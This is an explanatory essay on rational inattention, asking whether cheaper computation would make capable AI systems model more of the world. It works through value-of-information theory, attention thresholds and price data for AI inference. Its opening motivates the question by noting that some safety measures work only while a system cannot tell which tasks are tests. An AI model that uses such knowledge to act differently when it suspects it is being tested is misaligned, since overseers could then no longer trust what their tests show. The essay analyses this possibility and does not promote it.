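# Whether cheaper computation makes capable AI systems model more of the world

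## Why would a capable agent choose to leave something unmodeled?

Rational inattention means leaving a matter unexamined, or examining it only roughly, because learning more would take more resources than the knowledge is worth to the agent. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a shopper, a firm, a chess program, or an AI system that writes and runs software. Economists developed the idea to explain why people act on far less information than they have within reach. It also applies to AI systems because they too use time, memory, energy and data to find things out.

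Computation is one of the resources that modeling requires, and it can get cheaper. An AI system could then model things it used to ignore. Whether a capable enough system would end up ignoring very little matters in practice, because some AI safety measures work only while the system does not know something, such as which of its tasks are tests. An agent's world model is its predictions of what follows from each action in each situation, whether it stores them explicitly or its behavior merely implies them. A feature of the world is unmodeled if the agent keeps its default guess about it and devotes no information or computation to it.

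### Accurate beliefs as a subgoal

The argument for expecting capable agents to know a great deal is that knowledge helps them achieve their goals, whether or not they are curious. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. One is a drive to model their own operation. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the point to the outside world with the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot has reason to buy chess books, hire tutors and gather information about others through trade, spying or better sensors, because all of these help it win.

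In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Better reasoning is one of these aims, and for similar reasons he expects agents to value many kinds of information. The standard measure, called the value of information, is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before acting. In the usual formal model it is never negative, since an agent can always disregard what it has learned, and it is zero for any fact that will never change a decision.

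Bostrom says explicitly that many kinds of knowledge and rationality are useful to an agent, but far from all. If knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, or adds to storage and processing, an agent may do better with less of it. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Sometimes an agent can even do without logical consistency. A clever bookmaker can drain money from someone whose probabilities do not add up, but an agent that never bets loses little by leaving them inconsistent. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

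Omohundro accepts the same limit in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a 2008 talk in which he says a self-improving system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) shows how much computation this can require. Computing the best action in the straightforward way takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps, where N is the number of moments to plan over, S the number of possible sensory inputs at each moment and A the number of possible actions. If each is ten, that is 10²¹ steps, or about 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. Each further moment multiplies the work roughly a hundredfold, so if the price of computation fell a thousandfold, the same budget would cover about one and a half more moments. Brute force is the least efficient method, though, and practical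 systems approximate.

Omohundro goes on to describe systems that perform as well as their computing resources allow. As those resources grow, the best design moves from fixed responses to simple learning, then to memory of past episodes, deliberation, reasoning about its own reasoning, and finally full rationality. This predicts that more computation brings more modeling, but it concerns ideal designs and leaves open which features of the world an agent models at each stage. The claim that agents are pushed toward full rationality is also open to dispute. Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, by which others can exploit an agent whose choices do not amount to maximizing some numerical measure of its preferences. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become such a maximizer, and on Omohundro's own account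 real agents can only approximate one.

### Attention as a scarce good

Economists had argued much earlier that processing information requires attention, which is limited. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) cites a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) expressed this idea mathematically. In its model, an agent's actions can depend on what it observes only through a channel of finite capacity in Claude Shannon's sense, meaning a maximum number of bits per second.

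Counting attention in bits requires a measure of uncertainty, and Shannon's measure is entropy. Suppose a program must send a truck over a bridge or through a tunnel, and each is equally likely to be faster today. The program's uncertainty is one bit, the amount that one reliable yes-or-no answer would remove. If the bridge is faster on nine days out of ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the program could guess the bridge and usually be right. Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two routes are again equally likely to be faster, a traffic report that is right nine times in ten reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between the report and the faster route is 0.53 bits. A report chosen by coin toss would provide no information about the faster route.

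The version now common in economics replaces the fixed ceiling with a price. In the formulation that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, take as their benchmark, the agent maximizes

expected payoff − λ × (mutual information between its action and the state of the world),

where λ is the marginal cost of information, the price of one more unit of reduced uncertainty. The agent may shape its information in any way it likes: it can ask a vague question or a sharp one, and about any part of the matter. The formula measures information by the *action* for a reason. If two different observations would lead the agent to do the same thing, then paying to tell them apart was a waste, and an optimal agent does not do it.

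### One decision, with numbers

In the truck example, suppose the bridge is faster on nine days in ten and a wrong choice costs $100. That $100 is the stake, which is what the agent loses, by its own goals, for a given error. A program that never checks traffic will always pick the bridge and lose an average of $10 a day. A perfect traffic report would save all of that, so its value of information is $10 a day. The program should buy the daily report at $5 but not at $15.

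As a general rule, this sort of check is worthwhile only if the stake times the chance of being wrong exceeds the value of the resources it uses. The stake must be more than twice that value if the chance of error is 50 percent, ten times if it is 10 percent, and a hundred times if it is 1 percent. So an agent with a strong prior belief can leave a matter unexamined even when the stake is many times the value of the resources needed to check it.

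The result changes somewhat if the program can buy partial accuracy by the bit. In the truck example, the formula of Maćkowiak and colleagues implies that if the program looks at all, it buys just enough information to make its odds of being right equal 2 raised to the power (stake ÷ price per bit). If its odds are already better than that without looking, it buys nothing. The prior odds here are nine to one, so the program buys information only when the stake exceeds 3.17 times the price of a bit. For a $100 stake, that means a price below about $31.50 per bit.

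| Price per bit | Information bought | Chance of choosing the right route | Average cost per day, errors plus information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | none | 90% | $10.00 |
| $20 | 0.27 bits | 97% | $8.49 |
| $10 | 0.46 bits | 99.9% | $4.68 |

At $20 a bit, the program could afford certainty for $9.38 a day, but it does better by stopping at 97 percent. Maćkowiak and colleagues find the same pattern in a hiring decision. The employer rarely rejects an excellent candidate or hires a terrible one, and makes most mistakes on borderline candidates, where they do little harm. When an applicant's group looks good enough or bad enough in advance, the employer decides without examining the applicant.

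If every check takes a fixed amount of effort, an agent will leave some low-stakes matters unexamined even when it considers both possibilities equally likely. If effort is instead proportional to the number of bits acquired, and the agent can acquire arbitrarily small amounts, it will always learn a little about such evenly balanced matters, and will leave a matter wholly unmodeled only when it is already confident about the answer. The per-bit formula does not always match the effort that information really takes. For instance, people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, but the formula assigns the same effort to both distinctions. Still, in most models where information takes effort to acquire, actions track the world more closely when the stakes are higher or information is easier to get.

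A harder objection is that choosing what to ignore is itself a calculation, and a limited agent may get it wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that their model is a benchmark for repeated decisions, where an agent works out a good routine once or learns it from experience. They doubt that it describes a driver who has an instant to react when the car ahead bursts a tire and spins. The model also allows prior beliefs to be wrong, and wrong beliefs can misdirect attention as well as lead to bad decisions. Suppose the dispatching program were wrongly 99 percent sure of the bridge. At $20 a bit, it would buy no information, although it would have bought some with a correct prior. It would then keep losing $10 a day without getting the evidence that could correct its belief.

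### Three reasons for not knowing

In the truck example, the agent leaves something unmodeled because modeling it would take too many resources, and it would start modeling it if that requirement fell far enough. An agent may also have other reasons for leaving something unmodeled, and a lower resource requirement would not remove those.

Some knowledge costs too much. The agent would gain from having it, but by less than the bill.

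Some knowledge is worth nothing to an agent because it would not change any of the agent's choices. In an old puzzle from choice theory, a commuter who is indifferent between a train and a bus learns that there are two buses, identical except that one is red and one is blue. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, a rationally inattentive commuter has no reason to tell the buses apart and still takes the train half the time. Making color easier to detect would not change that, since no choice depends on the color. Extra precision can be worthless for the same reason. An employer who only needs to know whether a candidate meets a standard gains nothing from learning by how much the candidate exceeds it.

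Some knowledge would also do harm, as when an agent can make a credible commitment only by staying ignorant. The rule that information never has negative value excludes such cases. As Bostrom notes, it rests on the assumptions that the agent has no preferences about knowledge itself and that other agents cannot see into its mind.

Cheaper computation directly weakens only the first of these reasons, but it can also have an indirect effect. What is useful to know depends on an agent's goals and situation, and more computing power may give the agent new options. For example, the color of the bus would matter to the commuter if they became able to run a business repainting buses.

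### Which price has to fall

Even when an agent leaves something unmodeled only because it lacks resources, computation may not be the resource it lacks. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, separates three things that people tend to lump together. A person may fail to use freely available information because processing it takes capacity. A person or firm may pay for "wiring", such as subscriptions and data lines, that brings information in. And some information does not exist until someone investigates. In Sims's example, the head of a drug company might approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group on two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the odds are even beforehand, each yields one bit, but the number of bits is not a useful measure of the money or effort each would take.

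Cheaper computation lowers an AI system's cost of analyzing data it already has, such as rereading a long contract or working out what a stored set of measurements implies. It does much less to lower the cost of acquiring new data. In an example that Maćkowiak and colleagues take from Sims, an oil prospector has to drill a test well to learn whether there is oil. If a check costs $18 for drilling and $2 for analysis, free computation lowers the total from $20 to $18, and most things that weren't worth checking before still won't be.

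The market price of computation is also distinct from its shadow price to the agent, which is the payoff a unit would bring in its best alternative use. In Sims's model, the price of information is a shadow price, because attention spent on one matter is unavailable for another. Omohundro describes a counterpart for machines, the "resource balance principle", under which a rational system shifts computation, memory and sensors among its parts until a little more of a given resource would add the same expected payoff in every part.

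Suppose an AI system has a fixed allowance of 100 hours of computing a day. An hour rents for $2 on the market, and spending one to check some matter would save $10. The system should still skip the check if the best other use of that hour earns $20. Halving the rental price wouldn't change this if the allowance stayed the same, but a large enough increase in the allowance would, because the system could cover all its more valuable uses and still have an hour left for the check. The value of an hour's best alternative use is its shadow price, which equals the market price only for an agent that can buy as much computation as it likes. At the other extreme is an agent with no alternative use for its resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count and test them endlessly, since each repetition makes it slightly more certain and nothing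 else competes for the effort.

### The question in testable form

When computation gets cheaper or an agent's budget grows, one of three things can happen to the set of matters that the agent, with its goals fixed, leaves unmodeled. The set can shrink, with some matters dropping out and none joining. It can stay the same, as it would if the remaining ignorance came from missing data or concerned facts of no use to the agent. Or some matters can drop out while others join. Counting the matters isn't enough to tell these outcomes apart, because the set can stay the same size while its members change.

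An agent may stop modeling something when computation gets cheaper, because cheaper computation tends to bring larger tasks. A dispatching program that now runs five hundred trucks instead of one has many more uses for each hour of computing, and it may stop checking a side road. Which things the agent models then depends on how it spreads its attention across them.

In the theory, inattention shows in behavior when the state of the world varies and the agent's action does not. For example, a routing program that sends a truck over the bridge on both fast and slow days isn't checking traffic. But a commuter who boards whichever bus comes first, red or blue, might know the color perfectly well. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by adding a stake, such as a refund for riding the red bus, and seeing whether behavior begins to depend on the color. Making the information easier to obtain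 while holding the stake fixed then tests whether the difficulty of obtaining it explains the agent's ignorance, because ignorance with that cause will end at some point.

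## What does theory predict when information gets cheaper?

The truck dispatcher had one thing to find out each day, but most agents have thousands. Cheaper information changes both how many of them an agent looks into and how closely it looks. In the standard economic model, cheaper information can shrink the set of matters an agent leaves unmodeled but cannot enlarge it. How much the set shrinks depends on how steeply the stakes fall from the most important matter to the least.

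That prediction assumes that the harm from an error about one matter doesn't depend on errors about the others, and that the agent can buy any amount of information at a constant price. If errors interact, cheaper information may cause an agent to stop looking into something.

### The attention threshold

Suppose a program stocks a large shop and must estimate next week's demand for each product. It starts with a guess about product i, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance σᵢ². An error costs the shop its square times a weight wᵢ, called the stake, so being off by two crates costs four times as much as being off by one. If the program does no research on the product, the shop loses wᵢσᵢ² a week on average, which is the stake times the uncertainty.

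Research lowers the variance to some value vᵢ, and the average loss to wᵢvᵢ. If the program's beliefs follow the normal bell curve, this takes ½ ln(σᵢ²/vᵢ) nats of information, a nat being a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. At a price of λ per nat, the total bill for product i is

wᵢvᵢ + (λ/2) × ln(σᵢ²/vᵢ).

Cutting vᵢ slightly further saves wᵢ per unit of variance and costs λ/(2vᵢ) per unit. The saving is constant but the cost climbs as vᵢ shrinks, so the program should stop where they are equal, at vᵢ = λ/(2wᵢ). For some products that value lies above the variance the program started with. Research can't make the program more ignorant than it already was, so on those products it does none. The result is

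remaining variance = the smaller of σᵢ² and λ/(2wᵢ),

a rule that Kőszegi and Matějka (2018), in *An Attention-Based Theory of Mental Accounting*, prove for a more general setting. Multiplying through by wᵢ shows that the loss remaining on each product is the smaller of wᵢσᵢ² and λ/2. The program therefore researches a product only if the stake times the uncertainty exceeds λ/2, which is the attention threshold.

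This rule is usually called reverse water-filling, and Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, draws it as a row of bars. Each bar's height is the loss from knowing nothing about one product, and the penalty per unit of information, λ, sets a horizontal line across the row. The agent cuts taller bars down to the line and leaves shorter ones alone. Lowering λ lowers the line, so new bars extend above it and those that already did still do. Miao, Wu and Young (2022), in *Supplement to "Multivariate Rational Inattention"*, prove a corresponding result for correlated quantities, that the number of separate things the agent learns about falls as λ rises.

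How long a fact stays true also matters. If demand for a product drifts slowly, this week's research is still partly useful next week. Suppose nine tenths of any deviation from normal demand carries over from one week to the next, and the agent cares about future losses as much as present ones. The long-run threshold that Miao and colleagues derive then implies that the highest information price at which the product is worth researching is about five times as high as for a product with the same stake and uncertainty whose demand starts afresh every week. So when information is expensive, an agent will tend to know the lasting features of its surroundings and ignore the fleeting ones.

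### A hundredfold price cut

Suppose the shop's products are ranked by how much ignorance about each would cost, and the loss on product k is $100/k² a week. Ignorance then costs $100 a week for the top product, $25 for the second, $1 for the tenth and one cent for the hundredth. With an endless list of products, total ignorance would cost $164.49 a week. The table compares a threshold of $1 (a price of $2 per nat) with a threshold of one cent.

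| | Threshold $1 | Threshold $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Products the program researches | 9 | 99 |
| Remaining loss on those products | $9.00 | $0.99 |
| Remaining loss on all the others | $10.52 | $1.01 |
| Information bought | 7.9 nats | 96.8 nats |
| Spending on information | $15.84 | $1.94 |

The tenth product is exactly at the higher threshold, so it gets no research before the price cut. The hundredth is exactly at the lower threshold, so it gets none even after the cut. The hundredfold price cut therefore moves the program's research cutoff ten times further down the list.

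The program buys twelve times as much information but spends 88 percent less on it. About three quarters of the additional information concerns the 90 products it used to ignore, so in this example cheaper information mostly broadens the program's research. The rest concerns products it was already researching. For the top product, for instance, the amount of information rises from 2.3 nats to 4.6.

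The damage from ignorance also falls roughly tenfold, but its sources hardly change. At either price, a little over half of the loss comes from products that the program doesn't research at all.

These results depend on how quickly the stakes decline down the list of products. The next table repeats the hundredfold cut for four patterns of decline, each starting from a top product worth $100. The slowest decline needs a list of at least 10,000 products.

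| Loss from ignorance about product k | Products researched, before and after | Spending, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| $100/k | 99 → 9,999 | $96.78 → $99.94 |
| $100/k² | 9 → 99 | $15.84 → $1.94 |
| $100/k⁴ | 3 → 9 | $6.65 → $0.32 |
| Halves with each product | 7 → 14 | $17.68 → $0.66 |

If losses fall with a product's rank k as 1/k^a, a hundredfold cut in the price of information multiplies the number of researched products by about 100^(1/a). If losses halve at each rank, the same cut adds only about seven products, and a further hundredfold cut adds six or seven more. If a few products matter a great deal and the rest almost nothing, the price can fall a long way without changing what the program studies. The model doesn't determine which pattern holds in the world, so a prediction about AI systems made without empirical evidence on this point assumes the answer.

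Part of the price may be for data, as with the oil prospector's test well. If surveying customers accounts for a quarter of the $1 threshold, free computation would lower the threshold only to 25 cents, and the program would research 19 products instead of 99.

### What counts as one matter

Real quantities overlap. For example, a household deciding how much to spend on dinners and shows can't consider each purchase separately, because a second dinner is worth less to someone who has just had one. Kőszegi and Matějka show that such an agent regroups the unknowns into independent combinations, such as the sum or difference of two tastes, and applies the threshold rule to those.

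Suppose a household chooses among two kinds of dinner and two kinds of show, and each pair are close substitutes. It gains most from knowing which dinner and which show it prefers, because picking the wrong one is an easily avoided mistake that would leave it much worse off. In Kőszegi and Matějka's numerical example, when the attention price is 1 or more (in the model's units), the household considers nothing and buys a fixed mix. Below 1, it starts choosing between the dinners and between the shows, but keeps a fixed budget for each pair. Below 0.5, it begins moving money between dinners and shows. By the same formula, its total consumption responds to how much it wants to go out at all only when the price is below 0.25.

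As information gets cheaper, the agent therefore learns combinations of facts, and its losses determine the order. These may not be the facts an outside observer would list. Fulton repeats an example from Sims in which an agent needs to know only the sum of several quantities. The agent processes information so that its errors about the quantities tend to cancel, and it knows the sum much better than the individual quantities. Testing the agent on one quantity at a time would understate what it knows.

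### Higher stakes under a fixed price or a fixed capacity

Giving an agent more important work looks much like giving it cheaper information, and at a fixed price the two have the same effect on what it learns. Multiply every stake by a constant c, and the bill for product i becomes

c × wᵢvᵢ + (λ/2) × ln(σᵢ²/vᵢ).

Dividing the expression by c doesn't change which vᵢ minimizes it, and leaves the original problem with λ/c in place of λ. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, make the same point about choices from a menu. If the stocking program moves to a chain where every error does a hundred times the damage, it researches 99 products, just as it would if the price of information had fallen to a hundredth. The only difference is that it spends $193.56 on information, compared with $1.94 after the price cut.

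The equivalence fails when the agent has a fixed capacity. Suppose the program can process at most 7.9 nats a week. Multiplying every stake by 100 multiplies the benefit of every use of that capacity by 100, so the best allocation doesn't change. The program still researches nine products, and its remaining losses are 100 times larger.

Fulton's formula for the shadow price of information shows why. If the agent studies r matters and has a capacity of κ nats, the threshold is

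(geometric mean of the r losses from ignorance) × e^(−2κ/r).

When all the losses grow a hundredfold, the threshold does too, so the bars and the line in the picture rise together.

Raising the stake for one product can change which other products the program researches. Suppose ignorance about the top product becomes a hundred times as costly and nothing else changes. At a fixed price, the program buys more information about that product and doesn't change its research on the others. At a fixed capacity, the threshold rises from $1 to $1.76, and the program stops researching products eight and nine. Those two products are now unmodeled, although nothing about them has changed. Raising the capacity would bring them back, because the shadow price always falls as capacity grows.

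An AI system that can rent more machines for an important job is closer to the fixed-price case. One that must answer within a set number of steps is closer to fixed capacity. Matějka and McKay note that the two versions predict identical behavior within any one decision problem, once λ stands for the shadow price. Their predictions differ only when the problem changes, so an observer can't tell which version describes an agent by watching it do one job. The observer would have to change the stakes and see whether the agent learns more in total or only shifts its attention.

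### How much to learn about one matter

In the stocking example, the program can acquire any kind of information in any amount, however small. But an agent often has to use a source of fixed quality, and then a small amount of information may be worth nothing.

In the truck example, the bridge is faster on nine days in ten and a wrong choice costs $100. A traffic report that is right 80 percent of the time has no value, because the bridge is still the better bet even when the report recommends the tunnel. Improving the report's accuracy to 85 percent changes nothing. The report starts to change the program's choice only above 90 percent, and each percentage point beyond that saves $1 a day.

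The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that this pattern is common, even when actions can vary smoothly. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and the reasoning behind it. An agent with no information takes the same action whatever signal it receives. Making the signal very slightly informative changes how likely each reading is, but this gains nothing because every reading still leads to practically the same action. The agent also adjusts its action slightly in response to the signal. But it was already taking the best action given its beliefs, and near a maximum, a small adjustment changes the payoff by an amount proportional to the adjustment's square. The marginal value of information is therefore zero when the agent has none.

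The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Chade and Schlee construct cases where it fails. An agent who is indifferent between two actions can gain from a very weak signal. An agent can also gain from a small amount of information when it comes as a small chance of a conclusive report. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition sufficient for the theorem to hold that depends only on the information source, not on the agent's preferences.

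These exceptions explain why the theorem doesn't contradict the smooth demand in the stocking example. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) proves that if the agent can choose the most useful information of a given amount, measured by entropy or a similar function, then returns never increase and even the first tiny amount has positive value. If an adversary instead picks the least useful information of each amount, the first tiny amount has no value for almost every starting belief.

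In the truck example, the program saves the most per bit with a rare alarm that is right nine times in ten when it sounds. Each alarm sends the truck through the tunnel, which saves $100 nine times in ten and loses $100 the other time, for an average saving of $80. Each alarm carries 2.54 bits of information, so the saving is $31.55 per bit. In the per-bit model, the same program starts buying information when the price falls below that amount. A perfectly reliable alarm would save more each time but use more bits, so it would save only $30.10 per bit.

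An agent that can't design its own alarm may need several ordinary reports before any of them is useful. Suppose the program can buy independent reports, each right 80 percent of the time. A single report can't overturn its belief in the bridge, but two that both favor the tunnel can.

| Reports bought | Saving per day | Added by the last report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | $2.80 | $2.80 |
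| 3 | $4.40 | $1.60 |
| 4 | $5.74 | $1.34 |
| 5 | $6.77 | $1.02 |

At $1.50 a report, no number of reports is worth the cost, so the program buys none. At $1.45, it buys three a day. A five-cent price cut therefore raises its spending on reports from zero to $4.35 a day.

Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, find the same jump in a general model where an agent watches a noisy signal for as long as it chooses to pay. As the agent buys more information, the value of additional information rises from zero to a peak and then declines. The agent buys nothing until the price falls far enough, and then it buys a substantial amount. The smallest sum an agent spends when it buys averages more than 2.5 percent of the stakes. So what an agent models could change in sudden steps even if the price falls steadily.

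Once an agent has started buying, further price cuts matter less and less. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, show this for choices among finitely many actions when there are finitely many possible states of the world. With many independent observations, an agent goes wrong only if an unusually large share of them mislead it, and the probability of that falls exponentially. After n observations, the remaining loss is approximately

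c × ρⁿ/√n,

where c depends on the agent and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better sources. The next observation removes a fraction 1 − ρ of that loss. The agent keeps buying until this gain equals the price p. Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that change slowly gives

number of observations ≈ log p / log ρ.

For reports that are right 80 percent of the time, ρ is 0.8, so in the long run each report removes about a fifth of the remaining loss. In a simplified case where the loss starts at $50 and falls by exactly a fifth with every report, the agent buys 11 reports at $1 each, 21 at ten cents, and 31 at one cent. Every tenfold price cut adds about ten reports, while total spending drops from $11.00 to $2.10 to 31 cents. Making the decision a thousand times more important would likewise add only 31 reports.

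This confirms the other part of Keppo and colleagues' result, that the elasticity of demand (the percentage change in quantity for a one percent change in price) approaches zero as the price does. A price cut also adds fewer reports when the reports are more accurate. If they are right 90 percent of the time, ρ is 0.6, and a tenfold price cut adds only four or five reports. Moscarini and Smith find that when there are many possibilities to tell apart, the two hardest to distinguish determine ρ. An agent with plenty of cheap evidence will therefore mostly make errors between possibilities that are nearly alike.

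The logarithm depends on the choice being discrete. If the agent has to estimate a continuous quantity, such as travel time, averaging n measurements leaves a squared error proportional to 1/n. The best number of measurements is then proportional to 1/√p, so a hundredfold price cut leads the agent to take ten times as many. An agent that has to quote an arrival time can therefore keep using more traffic data well past the point where an agent that only has to pick a route has enough.

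### Options that drop out

The stocking program never stops modeling a product when information becomes easier to obtain, because its total error is the sum of its errors on each product. But when an agent must choose one option from a menu, learning about one option can make another irrelevant.

Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive agent chooses option i with probability proportional to Pᵢ × e^(vᵢ/λ), where vᵢ is the option's actual value and Pᵢ is how often the agent chooses it overall. Pᵢ can be zero, in which case the agent never chooses the option, however valuable it is in a particular state. The options with a positive Pᵢ form the consideration set. An option can be in this set only if e^(vᵢ/λ), divided by the weighted sum of the same quantity over all options in the set, averages 1 across the possible states. Caplin, Dean and Leahy derived the conditions for membership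 in this model, and Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, generalizes them to a wider family of information costs.

Because λ divides the payoff inside an exponential, cheap information favors options that are sometimes excellent over options that are always decent. An agent that can find out when a risky option is good can avoid it the rest of the time, so it matters less that the option is often bad. This suggests that a safe option might leave the set as λ falls. We can check this with one of Matějka and McKay's examples, in which a traveler chooses between two buses and a train.

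Suppose a traveler can take a train that is certain to be worth $7.50 or one of two buses. One bus is fast and worth $10, the other is slow and worth nothing, and the traveler doesn't know which is which. With these payoffs, their equations give a switch in behavior at $2.84 per bit of information. Above that price, the traveler always takes the train and learns nothing about the buses. Just below it, the traveler buys about 0.6 bits and picks the fast bus 92 percent of the time. At any price below $2.84, the traveler never takes the train. Cheaper information has therefore added both buses to the consideration set and removed the train.

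The traveler already knew what the train was worth, so this example covers options but not unmodeled matters. To include those, we can replace the one train with two, one worth $8 and the other $6, where the traveler again doesn't know which is which. At high prices the traveler ignores the buses and pays for a little information about the trains. When the price falls below $3.63 per bit, the traveler switches to studying the buses and stops telling the trains apart.

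The traveler's goals and options haven't changed, and the budget hasn't shrunk. Cheaper information alone has changed which matters go unmodeled. The traveler no longer models the trains, because knowing about them was useful only while finding the fast bus was too expensive.

The same could happen whenever an agent relies on a fallback or a rough proxy because inspecting the real thing takes too much effort. The theory shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also shows that this can't happen when losses are separate, as in the stocking example.

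### Which results depend on the cost formula

Most of these calculations use Shannon's measure for the cost of information. Kőszegi and Matějka say they know of no evidence on the precise form of attention costs. They defend the measure because it assigns the same cost to a given reduction in uncertainty whatever the uncertainty is about, so any pattern in what the agent learns must come from the benefits. This makes the model good for isolating the effect of stakes, but it leaves out differences in how hard things are to find out, and those differences may determine much of what an actual system ignores.

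The existence of a threshold doesn't depend on Shannon's formula. Suppose the stocking program pays for independent measurements, so that its cost is proportional to precision (one divided by the variance) instead of entropy. If c is the price of a unit of precision, the bill for product i becomes

wᵢvᵢ + c × (1/vᵢ − 1/σᵢ²),

which is smallest at vᵢ = √(c/wᵢ). Products with too little at stake still get no research, and a lower price still only adds products to the list. If all the products start with a variance of 1 and the stakes again fall as 100/k², cutting c from 1 to 0.01 takes the program from 9 products to 99, exactly as before.

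By contrast, whether the remaining losses are equal depends on the formula for the cost of information. When the program pays for precision, the remaining loss on a product it researches is √(c × wᵢ), so a product with a hundred times the stake has ten times the remaining loss. With Shannon's measure, the two losses would be equal. So an agent that pays for each measurement can remain noticeably wrong about the things that matter most to it.

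Csaba identifies two more predictions that are special to Shannon's measure. The first is about the ratio between the odds of a state after the agent has picked one option and the odds of the same state after it has picked another. A given change in payoffs changes this ratio by the same percentage whether the options initially differed by $1 or by $1 million. Csaba's family of cost functions lets that percentage vary, so attention can respond to incentives more or less strongly than Shannon's measure allows. The second prediction is that the agent never becomes completely certain of anything that affects its payoff, as long as information has a cost. Under some of Csaba's cost functions, it does become certain of such things.

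When information is cheap enough, the traveler loses interest in the trains under any formula for measuring information. A traveler with free information always takes the fast bus, and so has no use for knowing which train is better. The formula does determine whether looking into the trains is ever worthwhile when information is expensive, and it sets the information cost at which the traveler switches.

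## Is computation really getting cheaper for AI systems?

The cost of getting an AI system to perform at a given level fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But the best performance available at any given time has become more expensive, and the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026. λ is what an agent gives up to reduce its uncertainty. How far λ has fallen depends on how the agent gets its computation and what else it could use that computation for.

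Most of the price data concern inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Companies usually sell it by the token, a word or piece of a word. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap answer, because some models write much more than others before they answer. For example, a problem that takes one model 5,000 tokens at $10 per million costs 5 cents to solve, while the same problem costs 10 cents with a model that charges $2 per million but needs 50,000 tokens.

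### The price of a token

OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020. By February 2025, Google was charging 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses these two prices to show a 600-fold decline.

Du also groups models by price. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among models under 50 cents per million tokens, and about every 1.55 years among those between 50 cents and $5. Above $5, Du found no steady decline, partly because any model whose price falls below $5 leaves that group. Companies have kept introducing expensive models, even as cheap models have gained abilities that used to be expensive.

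A price also includes the seller's profit margin. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Early the next year, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du concludes that the higher price reflected market power more than cost. Buyers also save money when the margin shrinks, but prices can't keep falling this way once the margin is gone.

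### The cost of a fixed level of performance

In March 2025, the research organization Epoch AI picked scores that well-known models had achieved on six tests and tracked the price of matching them. Depending on the score, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher at 12 cents per million.

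The fastest price declines were also the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last. The declines are measured per token, so they don't account for the longer outputs of reasoning models. Epoch AI acknowledges this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) and adds that training models to do well on the tests may have exaggerated the trend.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived web pages. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell. Their main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

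| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software data are too sparse to rule out that the cost hasn't fallen at all. The savings also depend on switching to the best-value model. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the cost of reaching a given science score fell only 3.8-fold a year.

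An AI agent usually runs on one model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that companies seldom changed a proprietary model's token price after release. During the period they studied, an agent's computation therefore got cheaper mainly when someone moved the agent to a newer model. An agent could also save money by passing side questions to a cheaper model.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition among the companies that host these models should keep prices close to the cost of the chips. The cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Equivalent hardware was also getting about 30 percent cheaper each year. Without that effect, the declines would have been 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year.

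On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms therefore account for about 70 percent of the total decline in science and about half in mathematics. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest. "Algorithms" here covers all technical progress apart from hardware, including better training data and the training of small models to imitate large ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still used the 3.2-fold estimate, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

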